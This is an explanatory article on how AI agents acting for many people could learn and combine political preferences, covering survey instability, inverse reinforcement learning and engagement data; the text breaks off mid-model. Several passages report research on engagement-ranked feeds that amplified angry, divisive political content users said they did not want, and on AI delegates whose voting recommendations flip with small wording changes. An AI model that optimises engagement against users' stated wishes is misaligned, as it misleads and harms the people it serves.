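# How AI systems acting for many people could learn their political preferences and combine them

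## What does it mean for an AI to act for many people at once?

An AI system acts for many people when it makes or shapes a decision for a group based on what its members want. A program that cast a vote on each citizen's behalf would do this, and so does a chatbot trained on the ratings of thousands of people. The designers of such systems have to find out what each person wants, which researchers call preference elicitation when they do it by asking, interviewing or offering choices. They also have to combine many differing preferences into one ranking, choice or statement, which is called preference aggregation. Many of the newer methods for finding out what people want come from machine learning. Aggregation has an older literature, social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can make decisions.

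Politics makes both problems harder than they are in shopping or entertainment. In *Augmented Democracy*, a Q&A about his own proposal, the physicist César Hidalgo notes that film and music services already keep a virtual representation of each user and use it to pick the next film or song. A bad song wastes a few minutes of one listener's time, but a tax or a building permit affects everybody, including the people who opposed it, and nobody can opt out.

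Suppose a town of 19 residents owns one empty plot of land. The plot has room for apartments (A), a bus depot (B) or a community garden (C), but only one of them. Each resident has an AI representative, meaning an AI agent that votes, deliberates or bargains for that person. The residents are busy, so the 19 agents handle the decision.

### Four steps

Suppose one of the residents is a nurse who works nights. Her agent first has to learn what she wants. In Hidalgo's design, it can use active data, such as questionnaires and her own corrections, and passive data that she produces anyway through what she reads, buys and does on social media. She supplies all of it voluntarily and can take it back.

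Then the agent has to act, often on a question that she has never answered. In Hidalgo's version, the software combines her data with information about a bill to predict how she would vote on it. A model that predicts what a particular person would answer or choose is a digital twin. It becomes an AI representative only when its output is used to vote or negotiate. In his written answers, Hidalgo uses "digital twin" for both, which blurs the difference between predicting a person's choice and acting on that prediction with authority.

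The third step is to combine the preferences. Hidalgo imagines a bill that 30% of people support and 25% reject, while 45% abstain. He would send it back for rewriting until it had enough support, but a legislature that counts only the votes for and against would pass it, 30 to 25. The people and the predictions are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the procedure.

The last step is correcting mistakes. Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders describe it in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. Their proxy predicts a person's answer to a new policy question and checks the prediction with her. If she corrects it, the software updates its estimate of how often it needs to consult her, and she reconsiders how far to rely on it.

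That works for errors in learning and acting. If the nurse wanted the garden and her agent voted for the depot, she can see the vote and retrain the agent. But under some common voting rules, the option that most residents like least can win even if all 19 agents vote exactly as their owners wish. Retraining them would not help, because the fault would lie in how the town combined the votes. Both retraining agents and changing the voting rule do much less good once the builders have poured the concrete.

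### Preferences, rankings, utilities and rules

A preference is a comparison between options, such as the nurse's preference for the garden over the depot. A ranking puts all the options in order, which requires that she can compare every pair and that her comparisons do not run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Without ties, there are six possible rankings of three options.

Utility is a number attached to each option, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Suppose the nurse gives the garden 10, the apartments 9 and the depot 0, while her neighbour gives them 10, 1 and 0. They rank the options identically, but she would be nearly as content with the apartments as with the garden, while he would find the apartments almost as bad as the depot. A ranking leaves out this difference in intensity, which is how strongly a person prefers one option to another. The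 numbers capture intensity only if the size of the gaps between them matters. If only the order matters, 3, 2 and 1 would represent her preferences as well as 10, 9 and 0. Adding her numbers to his also assumes that a point on her scale is worth the same as a point on his, which isn't guaranteed by their filling in the same questionnaire.

A preference profile is the list of everyone's preferences. If R₁ stands for the ranking of resident 1, and so on, the town's profile is (R₁, R₂, …, R₁₉). A voting rule is a fixed procedure *f* that takes a profile and returns a collective choice:

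*f*(R₁, R₂, …, R₁₉) = A, B or C.

"The option with the most first places wins" is such a rule, if it also specifies what happens in a tie. Because the rule is fixed before anybody has seen the ballots, it must give an answer for every possible profile. With 19 residents and six possible rankings for each, there are 6¹⁹ profiles, or about 609 trillion. A rule that treats all residents alike needs only the number of people who hold each ranking, which reduces the list to 42,504 cases. Sensible rules give different answers in some of those cases, and no rule is neutral in every respect that people care about.

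*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Talmon and colleagues on three uses for AI: eliciting preferences, delegating votes, and designing the voting rule itself. AI could design the rule to reflect historical patterns, for instance, or how satisfied a community is with the results. If a town used AI to design its voting rule, software would both cast the votes and propose how to count them.

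### One agent each, or one system for everybody

Using the 19 agents is one way to organise the task. Each agent learns about one person and acts for them, and a separate procedure then combines the agents' outputs. The town clerk could publish the 19 ballots, and anyone who doubted the result could recount them or try another rule for combining them.

The town could instead run a single system that reads everyone's surveys and letters and returns one recommendation for the plot. An early example is Sam, a virtual politician that developers in New Zealand built to learn New Zealanders' preferences. Hidalgo observes that Sam represents people as a collective, whereas his own proposal gives each person a separate representative. A language model that a company trains on many people's ratings is also collective, because training combines their preferences whether or not anyone chose a voting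 rule. Such a system may not produce a ballot that the nurse can inspect, so she may be unable to tell whether it misread her views or read them correctly and gave her neighbours' views more weight.

Some writers prefer the personal arrangement on principle. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on Schneier's website, holds that democratic uses of AI should decentralise power by strengthening individual people rather than automating the decisions of a central authority. But giving people separate agents does not guarantee decentralisation. Hidalgo notes that if every citizen's twin simply copied the vote of the district's elected member, the result would be the same as today's legislature. As a safeguard, he proposes building the system like email, on a shared protocol with many providers. Each person would keep their data in their own store and choose a prediction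 algorithm from an open marketplace. He admits that such systems are harder to update than a platform with one owner.

### Too many decisions

People who propose AI representatives start from the same complaint, that citizens have too little time and attention for the decisions made in their name. In his TED talk, Hidalgo gave figures for the 114th United States Congress, which sat for two years. The House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, and over 300 became law. A citizen who wanted a say on every bill in both chambers would have had to consider about twelve a day.

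Experiments in direct democracy have not attracted many participants either. Decide Madrid let residents vote on public spending, €30 million in the round Hidalgo cites, and only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual project had asked the public simple questions about Senate bills for over a decade, and a typical bill attracted a few thousand answers. Hidalgo concludes that people are short of "cognitive bandwidth" and that better channels of communication will not give them more. The figures show that participation is low but are weaker evidence about why, since people who have the time may still stay away because they are bored or doubt that their vote will change anything. Hidalgo's talk allows for such reasons, since he explains the 24% turnout in a New York mayoral election by saying that people are tired of politicians.

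Representative government is the usual remedy for the shortage, but Schneier and Sanders think it loses too much information. Voters send coarse signals every few years, on a handful of prominent issues, and the winner works out the rest. In *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, stresses that voters cannot watch their representatives closely, which leaves the representatives free to follow their own ideology, make deals with special interests or get lazy. Another remedy is liquid democracy, in which a person gives their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on. Hidalgo objects that a few people end up deciding for long chains of followers, much as elected representatives decide for voters.

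### What the proposals would hand over

Hidalgo dates his idea, which he called augmented democracy, to a conversation in Santiago on 11 January 2018. It would split party programmes into separate issues. He told the TED audience that politicians are "packages". A voter who is progressive on some issues and conservative on others has to accept somebody else's combination, whereas a software agent could represent that one voter on each question separately, in a senate with as many senators as there are citizens. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis that builds on the idea, explains that the packages exist because they cut the number of options a citizen has to think about. If the nurse can vote on the plot, the parking charges and the school timetable separately, instead of choosing a mayor with a position on all of them, she has three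 questions to study instead of one. The agent is meant to do that extra work, so the case for separating the issues depends heavily on how well the agent does it.

Hidalgo would let each user decide how much the agent does without asking, from running on autopilot to seeking approval for every decision. Schneier and Sanders describe a range that begins with advice on candidates, donations and ballot measures. "Far more speculatively", they suggest that a voter could authorise the proxy to cast the vote. Proxies could then vote at any time of year, on ballots with hundreds of items and elaborate menus of options rather than just yes or no. At the far end of the range, they imagine a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote, each asking the person it represents for instructions on the issues that person cares about most. They would also consider proxies for those who have no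 vote, such as children, animals and future generations.

Hall wants to give each citizen a "tireless, automated delegate", and much of its work would be clerical. It could follow school board meetings and flag decisions that affect its owner, file comments on proposed regulations, or claim benefits that its owner never got round to claiming. It could also suggest how to vote, or serve as a policymaker under human supervision. In his own experiments, Hall found that agents' stated values shift as they work and that small changes of wording can flip their voting recommendations. He also acknowledges that the companies supplying the underlying models can change an agent's behaviour at any time. This control makes the two arrangements harder to tell apart, because 19 agents that all run on one company's model may share whatever slant the company has built in. Hall discloses consulting income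 from Meta and from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain projects, and says that his writing is independent of it.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, came to the same idea through online organisations. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members typically vote on spending and rules with digital tokens, and software can carry out the result. *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (The Block, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he criticised this kind of voting as inefficient and open to capture, and suggested using AI to reduce decision fatigue. In a post of 21 February 2026, he proposed giving each member a personal language model that would vote on their behalf, based on their writing, conversations and stated preferences. If the model were unsure how the member would vote on an important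 matter, it would give them the relevant context and ask. Much like Hidalgo, Buterin complained that ordinary delegation leaves supporters with no influence once they have chosen a delegate. He also wanted participants to pool what they know before anyone asks for their views, arguing that averaging poorly informed opinions does not produce a well-informed decision. In confidential matters such as pay disputes, he suggested, a member's model could read private documents inside a secure environment and release only its judgment.

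None of these authors wants to begin with a national parliament. Hidalgo asked for unofficial systems with non-binding votes in universities, libraries and non-profits, and a year after his talk he still thought the technology was too weak to build competent twins. Language models have since improved the technology. Hall would start with shareholder votes, DAO proposals and school boards, and he reports that JPMorgan is already building an AI system to vote on $7 trillion of client assets, presumably with people still involved.

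All the proposals also assume that people already have political preferences for the agent to learn. Schneier and Sanders question this, though they are hopeful about proxies on the whole. They take from Aristotle a view of democracy in which people form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate. A busy person with a good agent might give up those activities. The nurse may have no opinion about the plot until she has argued with her neighbours about it.

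## Do people have stable political preferences for an AI to learn?

Suppose the nurse's agent asks her in May what the town should do with the plot, and she says the garden. In June it asks again in the same words, and she says the apartments. The agent has to vote in July. It could use her later answer, ask a third time, or conclude that she has no real opinion. The right choice depends on why her answer changed. Such changes are common in surveys, and political scientists have argued about them since the 1960s.

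### Converse's coin-tossers

Philip Converse started the argument in 1964 with an analysis of a panel survey, which had asked the same national sample of Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

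Converse doubted that many people had changed their minds in two years. If opinions had drifted, people's 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but the 1958 answers predicted no better. This pattern would appear if some people held a fixed view and the rest answered at random each time. That model fitted the answers almost perfectly on the role of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, where Converse put the share of people with a real opinion at under 20%. It fitted other issues less well, which he attributed to a small group who had changed their minds. The random answers, given by people who had no opinion but were asked for one, became known as non-attitudes.

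The figure of 13 in 20 could arise if 30% of people held a fixed view on a two-sided question and the other 70% tossed a coin. Everyone in the first group and half of the second would repeat their answer, which makes 30 + 35 = 65%, or 13 in 20. In the town, that would be about six residents with a view on the plot and 13 without one. Asking everybody three times would not reliably separate the two groups, because a quarter of the coin-tossers would give the same answer each time. They would make up about 37% of the residents who looked perfectly consistent.

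Converse thought most people did have opinions about some things. Their party loyalty was far more stable than their answers to any policy question, and people who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers about it. The nurse, for example, might have a firm view about hospital parking but none about the depot.

### Blaming the questions

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen replied that people's answers were inconsistent because survey questions and their answer options are vague. Someone with a settled view may still waver between a 4 and a 5 on a seven-point scale. When Achen estimated this vagueness and allowed for it in the earlier data, it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

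The simplest version of the idea treats an answer at time *t* as a fixed attitude *a* plus a fresh error *e*ₜ:

*x*ₜ = *a* + *e*ₜ.

If the errors are independent of the attitude and of one another, the correlation between any two interviews is

*r* = Var(*a*) / (Var(*a*) + Var(*e*)),

where Var, the variance, measures how widely the values spread across people. A correlation of 1 means that the first answers predict the second perfectly, and 0 means that they are no help. The formula contains no term for time, so in this model too, the 1956 answers predict the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers do. The pattern that led Converse to his coin-tossers is also what one would expect from people with fixed opinions and vague questions.

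Averaging should then reveal the fixed opinions, because independent errors partly cancel. If *k* equally good questions measure the same attitude, the correlation between the averages is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation for a single question. If *r* is 0.4, averaging four questions raises the correlation to 0.73, and averaging ten raises it to 0.87. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many survey questions and concluded that stable policy opinions were common, at least within broad areas such as economic policy.

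But averaging reduces random variation from any source. As Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) point out in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, the average of ten opinions will be steadier than one even if the opinions themselves fluctuate. To separate the two explanations, they looked for people whose answers stayed unstable after averaging. They used American and British panels from the 1970s to 2016 in which interviewers had also asked where the parties or candidates stood on each issue. A person passed on an issue by placing the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews. On scales that averaged four economic questions, the correlation between interviews was 0.82 for people who passed on all four issues and 0.34 for those who passed on none, even though both groups' answers were averaged over the same questions.

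The same person also gave steadier answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they didn't, so careless respondents cannot explain the whole difference. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. On abortion and on busing to desegregate schools, however, even people who could not place the parties had moderately stable views.

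This is strong evidence against blaming the wording alone, though a defender of Achen could answer that a question about "government services" is vaguer to someone who has never followed the debate. Studies disagree about who has stable opinions. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* used panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and a statistical model that separates people's preferences from the effects of question format, and it found considerable stability at every level of political sophistication. But such a model can treat real instability as measurement error, an objection Freeder and colleagues raise against similar corrections. Research summarised by Michigan State University found that identifying with an ideology predicted stable positions in both the United States and the Netherlands, while education and interest in politics did not.

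People can give stable answers to questions they haven't thought about. Freeder and colleagues allow that some people know their party's position and simply adopt it. If the nurse does this, her agent will predict her answers well until the party changes its position.

### Several reasons at once

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both the view that people answer as if tossing a coin and the view that they have fixed attitudes. They began with Americans who had answered the same questions in January and June 1980. Only 45–55% gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Only some of the rest switched sides. On relations with Russia, 13% moved between wanting more cooperation and wanting a tougher line, and on government services, 10% moved between wanting to cut them and wanting to keep them. The other changes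 were into or out of the middle position or "unsure".

Zaller and Feldman argue that most people have reasons for both sides of most issues. When asked for an opinion, people average whichever reasons come to mind, and these are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently. One teacher in their study strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher may have held the same mix of beliefs throughout but drawn on different ones each time.

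Zaller and Feldman looked for such mixtures in a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. Interviewers asked about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and wrote down the thoughts behind the answers. Among people who answered first and explained afterwards, 36–48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among those asked to think first, about 75% did. The second figure is harder to interpret, because the interviewers asked this group for thoughts about each side in turn, which may have produced some of the ambivalence.

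Suppose the nurse has ten reasons that bear on the plot, six for the garden and four for the apartments, and answers according to the first one that comes to mind. If each is equally likely, she will say "garden" 60% of the time, and the chance that she gives the same answer in two interviews is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.5 for someone who tosses a coin. An agent could hardly tell the two apart from two answers, even though the nurse leans towards the garden. It would learn more from her reasons than from a third answer. Recent experience may also change her answer, perhaps even to "depot" if she has just waited forty minutes in the rain for a night bus.

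### Preferences made by the question

The nurse's mix of six reasons to four exists before anyone asks her about it. Some psychologists make a stronger claim, that people often construct a preference while answering and that the form of the question affects what they construct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. One example is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in 1971. People who choose A over B in a direct choice may still give B a higher score when they rate the two separately. If the nurse does this with the garden and the apartments, an agent that asks her to choose and an agent that asks her for scores will cast opposite votes for her, both based on her own answers.

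The order of questions can matter just as much. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which pollsters asked half of a sample whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 37% said yes. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most favoured, and 73% of this half then said the United States should admit communist reporters. The order of the questions would have changed the result of a referendum.

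The effect of question order is systematic, so it does not average out as random error does. Asking more people in the same order would only have measured 37% or 73% more precisely. It is also hard to say which figure is distorted. The earlier question may have pushed people towards an answer they would not otherwise have given, or it may have reminded them of a principle of fair treatment they already held. Randomising the order would measure the effect, but it would not settle which answer to use.

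In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on people's ratings of its outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether these ratings express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. In an analysis of two sets of ratings, the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. Inconsistent raters can therefore change the outcome, but the analysis doesn't show that the remaining raters were right.

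Consistency is also a limited test, because two people could each answer consistently for years while interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The same could happen if the town's survey asked about "affordable" apartments, which the nurse might take to mean subsidised rents and her neighbour might take to mean merely cheaper flats.

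### Changing one's mind

An agent that treats every changed answer as error will miss the occasions when its owner has changed her mind. The time between two answers can help distinguish error from a real change. In one set of surveys that *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses as a human benchmark, people answered the same items ten days apart and crossed the midpoint of the scale in 8.1% of cases. Few of them probably reconsidered their politics in that time. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) compared where respondents placed themselves on an ideological slider at the start and end of a single survey. The two placements were close but differed enough that the study recommends treating each as a draw from a narrow range.

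Over longer periods, real changes in preference become hard to distinguish from noise. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) analysed 3,712 households where the same person said in both 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take. The two answers had a correlation of 0.47, and 41% of people changed theirs. The 2008 financial crisis came between the interviews, so some people surely had good reason to change. The average answer barely moved, which is consistent with noise but also with some people becoming bolder while others became more cautious.

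Repeating a question within a session as well as between sessions helps distinguish inconsistent answers from changes of mind, since people have little time to change their minds within a session. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in several sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and the same six came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the repeated choices changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was harder.

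The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see which facts about the patients mattered to them. Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Others varied with no clear direction, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. Models trained on people's choices were less accurate for participants with unstable preferences, and their errors for these participants grew over time. The study concerned kidneys rather than politics, but the nurse's agent faces the same problem of whether to follow a person's old choices or new ones when they change. Keswani and colleagues think this depends on whether the person has adopted new values or was merely tired, which is often impossible to tell from the choices alone.

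### When the options change the answer

The economist Amartya Sen described a kind of inconsistency that needs no correction. A dinner guest who finds one apple left in the bowl politely takes nothing, but if there are two apples, she takes one. Her first choice seems to show that she prefers nothing to an apple, and her second seems to show the opposite. In another of his examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would leave if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the person would have learned something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine.

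Both cases break a standard condition of consistent choice, that someone who picks an option from a long list should still pick it from a shorter list that includes it. Sen's examples show menu dependence, in which a choice between two options reasonably varies with what else is available. The nurse, too, might choose the apartments when the ballot offers only apartments and a depot, but choose the depot when the council adds the garden, because she infers from the addition that the council does not think the housing shortage is urgent. An agent that had stored "apartments above depot" as a permanent fact about her would then vote wrongly.

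A defender of fixed preferences can reply that the options were badly described. The guest doesn't object to apples, only to taking the last one, so "the last apple" and "an apple" are different options. This makes her choices consistent, but enough redescription can make any set of choices consistent, even those of someone who decides by tossing a coin. The reason given for her choice must therefore also predict what she does in other cases. If she objects to taking the last apple, she should also leave the last slice of cake, and an agent could check whether she does.

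### What the agent should record

If the nurse's answers vary because the questions are vague, her agent should ask more questions about the plot and average her answers. Averaging her answers on taxes, health and crime may give a steady estimate of her general politics, but the agent might still have to guess what she thinks about a garden.

If she is ambivalent, the agent can store a distribution, such as 60% garden and 40% apartments. The ballot takes only one choice, so the agent needs a rule for picking it. Suppose all 19 residents lean 60 to 40 towards the garden. If every agent votes for the likelier option, the garden wins 19–0 and the town looks unanimous. If every agent instead picks at random, with a 60% chance of choosing the garden, the expected result is about 11–8, and the garden loses almost one time in five. The town should therefore publish the distributions along with the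 votes.

When her view depends on circumstances, the agent should record them with it: which options were on the list, what she knew, how the agent phrased the question and when she answered. If she prefers the apartments "if the rents are subsidised", a record that leaves out the condition is misleading. Recording the date also helps the agent update her view when she changes her mind after reflection, without treating every answer she gives when tired as a change of mind.

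Sometimes the agent should report that it has found no view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes from training data or giving them less weight. In an election, the same rule would take away the nurse's vote, so she should at least have to agree to it. There is still a considerable case for abstaining. Suppose six residents have real views and favour the garden over the apartments by 4–2, while the agents of the other 13 vote at random. The garden then loses about 29% of the time. If the 13 abstain, it always wins, but six people have decided for all 19. The agent could instead tell the nurse that she doesn't seem to have a view yet and offer her information that might help her form one. As with the reporters, what it told her first could affect the view she formed.

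## Can an AI infer what people want from what they do?

Asking the nurse about the plot can change what she thinks of it, so her agent might do better to watch what she already does. Collecting the passive data in Hidalgo's design takes none of her time, and she did not produce it to please an interviewer. If she spends her free Sundays weeding a friend's allotment, that seems like better evidence of her views on the garden than a survey answer.

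A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do, while a stated preference is what the person says they want. In 1948 the economist Paul Samuelson based a theory of consumption on revealed preferences. If a shopper who can afford either apples or pears buys apples, an economist can conclude that she prefers them, provided she chooses rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this as a reasonable approximation in many cases but warn against taking it too far. Someone who fails to achieve a goal they could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

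### Working back from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action or outcome, and a program searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) develops three methods for doing this, and all three face the difficulty that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a function that scores everything zero explains any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other.

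Ng and Russell suggested choosing a function under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero function, but it is a convention for breaking ties and adds no evidence about the person. An AI using it could infer that a nurse who barely prefers the garden longs for it.

They also assumed that the person's behaviour was the best way to achieve their goals. But people get tired, put things off and hold false beliefs, so an agent that makes this assumption will take some of their mistakes for wishes.

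### Goals and ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function *R*, which represents the person's goals, and a planner *p*, which turns those goals into actions and includes the person's habits, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *π* = *p*(*R*), and cannot observe *R* or *p* directly.

Suppose the nurse has voted for more green space in each of the last ten local ballots. She may want green space and vote accordingly. She may detest it and always vote for the option she likes least, or she may have no preference and tick the same box out of habit. Each explanation fits all ten votes and predicts the same eleventh. Watching her for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows how a person would act in every situation. For any behaviour and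 any goals, there is a planner that ignores the goals and produces the behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goals.

Nobody believes that the nurse sabotages herself with perfect consistency, but her agent can't rule this out by choosing the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's main result. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner together. If we start with the correct account of the nurse, reverse every score in her reward function and make the planner seek low scores, the two changes cancel. Her behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, so the agent can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants the garden or dreads it.

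Some useless accounts are probably simpler than the correct one. One of them assigns a score of 1 to whatever the nurse does and 0 to everything else, which makes her perfectly rational. A correct account would need much more detail, such as how far the order of options on a ballot sways her and whether it sways her more after a night shift. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture, since nobody can write out the correct account and measure its length. Program length also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the correct account a one-character name. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, which seems fair, but "unreasonable" is not a precise criterion.

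People nevertheless work out each other's wishes from behaviour every day, and they often agree on what those wishes are. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. One may be that people seldom work against their own aims. The designers of the nurse's agent would have to build in some of these assumptions. She might reasonably ask to see them, because they determine which of her actions the agent treats as mistakes.

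### Caring more or choosing more carefully

Researchers often assume that people choose noisily, which means that they usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and slip more often when the options are close in value. In the standard version, the chance of choosing option *x* is proportional to exp(*βU*(*x*)), where *U*(*x*) is its utility and *β* controls how closely choices follow utility. At *β* = 0 the person picks at random, and as *β* grows they pick the best option almost every time. With only the garden and the apartments to choose from,

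P(garden) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × gap)),

where the gap is the utility of the garden minus that of the apartments.

If the nurse picks the garden 88% of the time, *β* × gap is about 2. She might care a good deal and choose rather carelessly (a gap of 2 with *β* = 1), or care half as much and choose more carefully (a gap of 1 with *β* = 2). Observing a thousand more choices would measure the product more precisely but would not help separate the gap from *β*. The model also treats any inner conflict as noise, so the ambivalent people whom Zaller and Feldman interviewed would produce the same kind of record as people who sometimes choose by mistake.

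Observing her in varied circumstances can settle some other questions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, in a noisy-choice model of this type, an observer can narrow down what people want by watching them pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments or with different degrees of patience. But if *β* is unknown, doubling every utility and halving *β* leaves the probability of every choice unchanged in any environment.

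This matters when anyone adds up different people's preferences. Suppose the nurse's neighbour picks the apartments over the garden 82% of the time, which makes his product 1.5. If *β* is 1 for both of them, the garden wins by 2 to 1.5. But if the nurse is the more careful chooser, with *β* = 2, her gap shrinks to 1 and the apartments win by 1.5 to 1. The agents would see the same choices in either case. A voting rule that uses only rankings would avoid this problem because it doesn't count how strongly people prefer an option.

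### Votes, silences and clicks

Political behaviour is harder to interpret than shopping. If the nurse does not vote on the plot, she may be indifferent, on shift, sure that her side will win without her, or too fed up with the council to take part. An agent that recorded every abstention as indifference would mistake frustration with the council for contentment.

A vote can mislead an agent as badly as an abstention can. Suppose seven of the 19 residents most want the depot, seven most want the apartments and five most want the garden. All five garden supporters prefer the apartments to the depot. They expect the garden to lose, so they vote tactically for the apartments, which win 12 to 7. An agent that learned from the ballots would conclude that nobody wants a garden. To interpret those five votes correctly, it would need to know how the five expected everyone else to vote.

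Conformity is another explanation. The nurse might sign a petition for the depot because it hangs in the staff room and all her colleagues have signed it.

Reading habits can even suggest the opposite of what a person wants. Suppose a third of residents want the depot, and that opponents, being worried, click on 60% of the stories about it while supporters click on 40%. When the nurse clicks on one, the chance that she supports the depot falls from 33% to 25%. An agent that treated clicks as approval would wrongly raise its estimate of her support.

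Clicks also depend on what a website shows her. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers reduced how much content Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics. Participants clicked on, liked and shared less of this content in total, but they engaged with a larger proportion of what they saw. An AI could therefore infer that their interest had fallen or risen, depending on whether it used their total clicks or their click rate.

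### What people click and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared revealed and stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. Twitter's feed ranked tweets by predicting how a user would respond to them, such as by replying, sharing or lingering. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm selected, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

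Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets lower than the recent political tweets, by 0.18, even though Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75, and its tweets in general left readers feeling worse about the other political side.

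Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. If the nurse's agent chose her news this way, she might hear very little of the case for the depot.

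A difference of 0.18 is small, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The re-ranking also had only a small pool of tweets to draw from, half already selected for engagement. The study shows that time spent on a site is a poor measure of what people say they want from its political content, but not that stated preferences would better predict how anyone votes, because it covered tweets rather than policies.

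More recent research suggests that some kinds of behaviour are much better evidence than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as caring or tradition, and compared these with the values each user reported. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15.

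People's likes and reposts matched their stated values. Their replies barely did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts they want to argue with. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest this may create a loop in which users argue with a post and the algorithm shows them more posts of the same kind. They did not test this causally, and their data on individual engagement comes from only 149 people. A replication again found a negative correlation between replies and values for Democrats, but a very small positive one for Republicans.

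### Why longer sessions are ambiguous

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' happiness and not about advertising revenue. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

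Their model splits a user into a reflective self, who wants a certain amount and then wants to stop, and an impulsive self, who carries on whenever the last item was tempting. After each item, *q* is the chance that the reflective self still wants more, and *p* is the chance that the impulsive self will carry on regardless. An item that the reflective self wants is worth *v* to it on average, and the time would be worth *W* if spent elsewhere. As long as the user visits at all, the expected length of a session is

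*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

items, and the expected benefit to the reflective self is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The terms containing *q* cover the items she wanted, and the terms containing *p* cover what she consumed after she had had enough.

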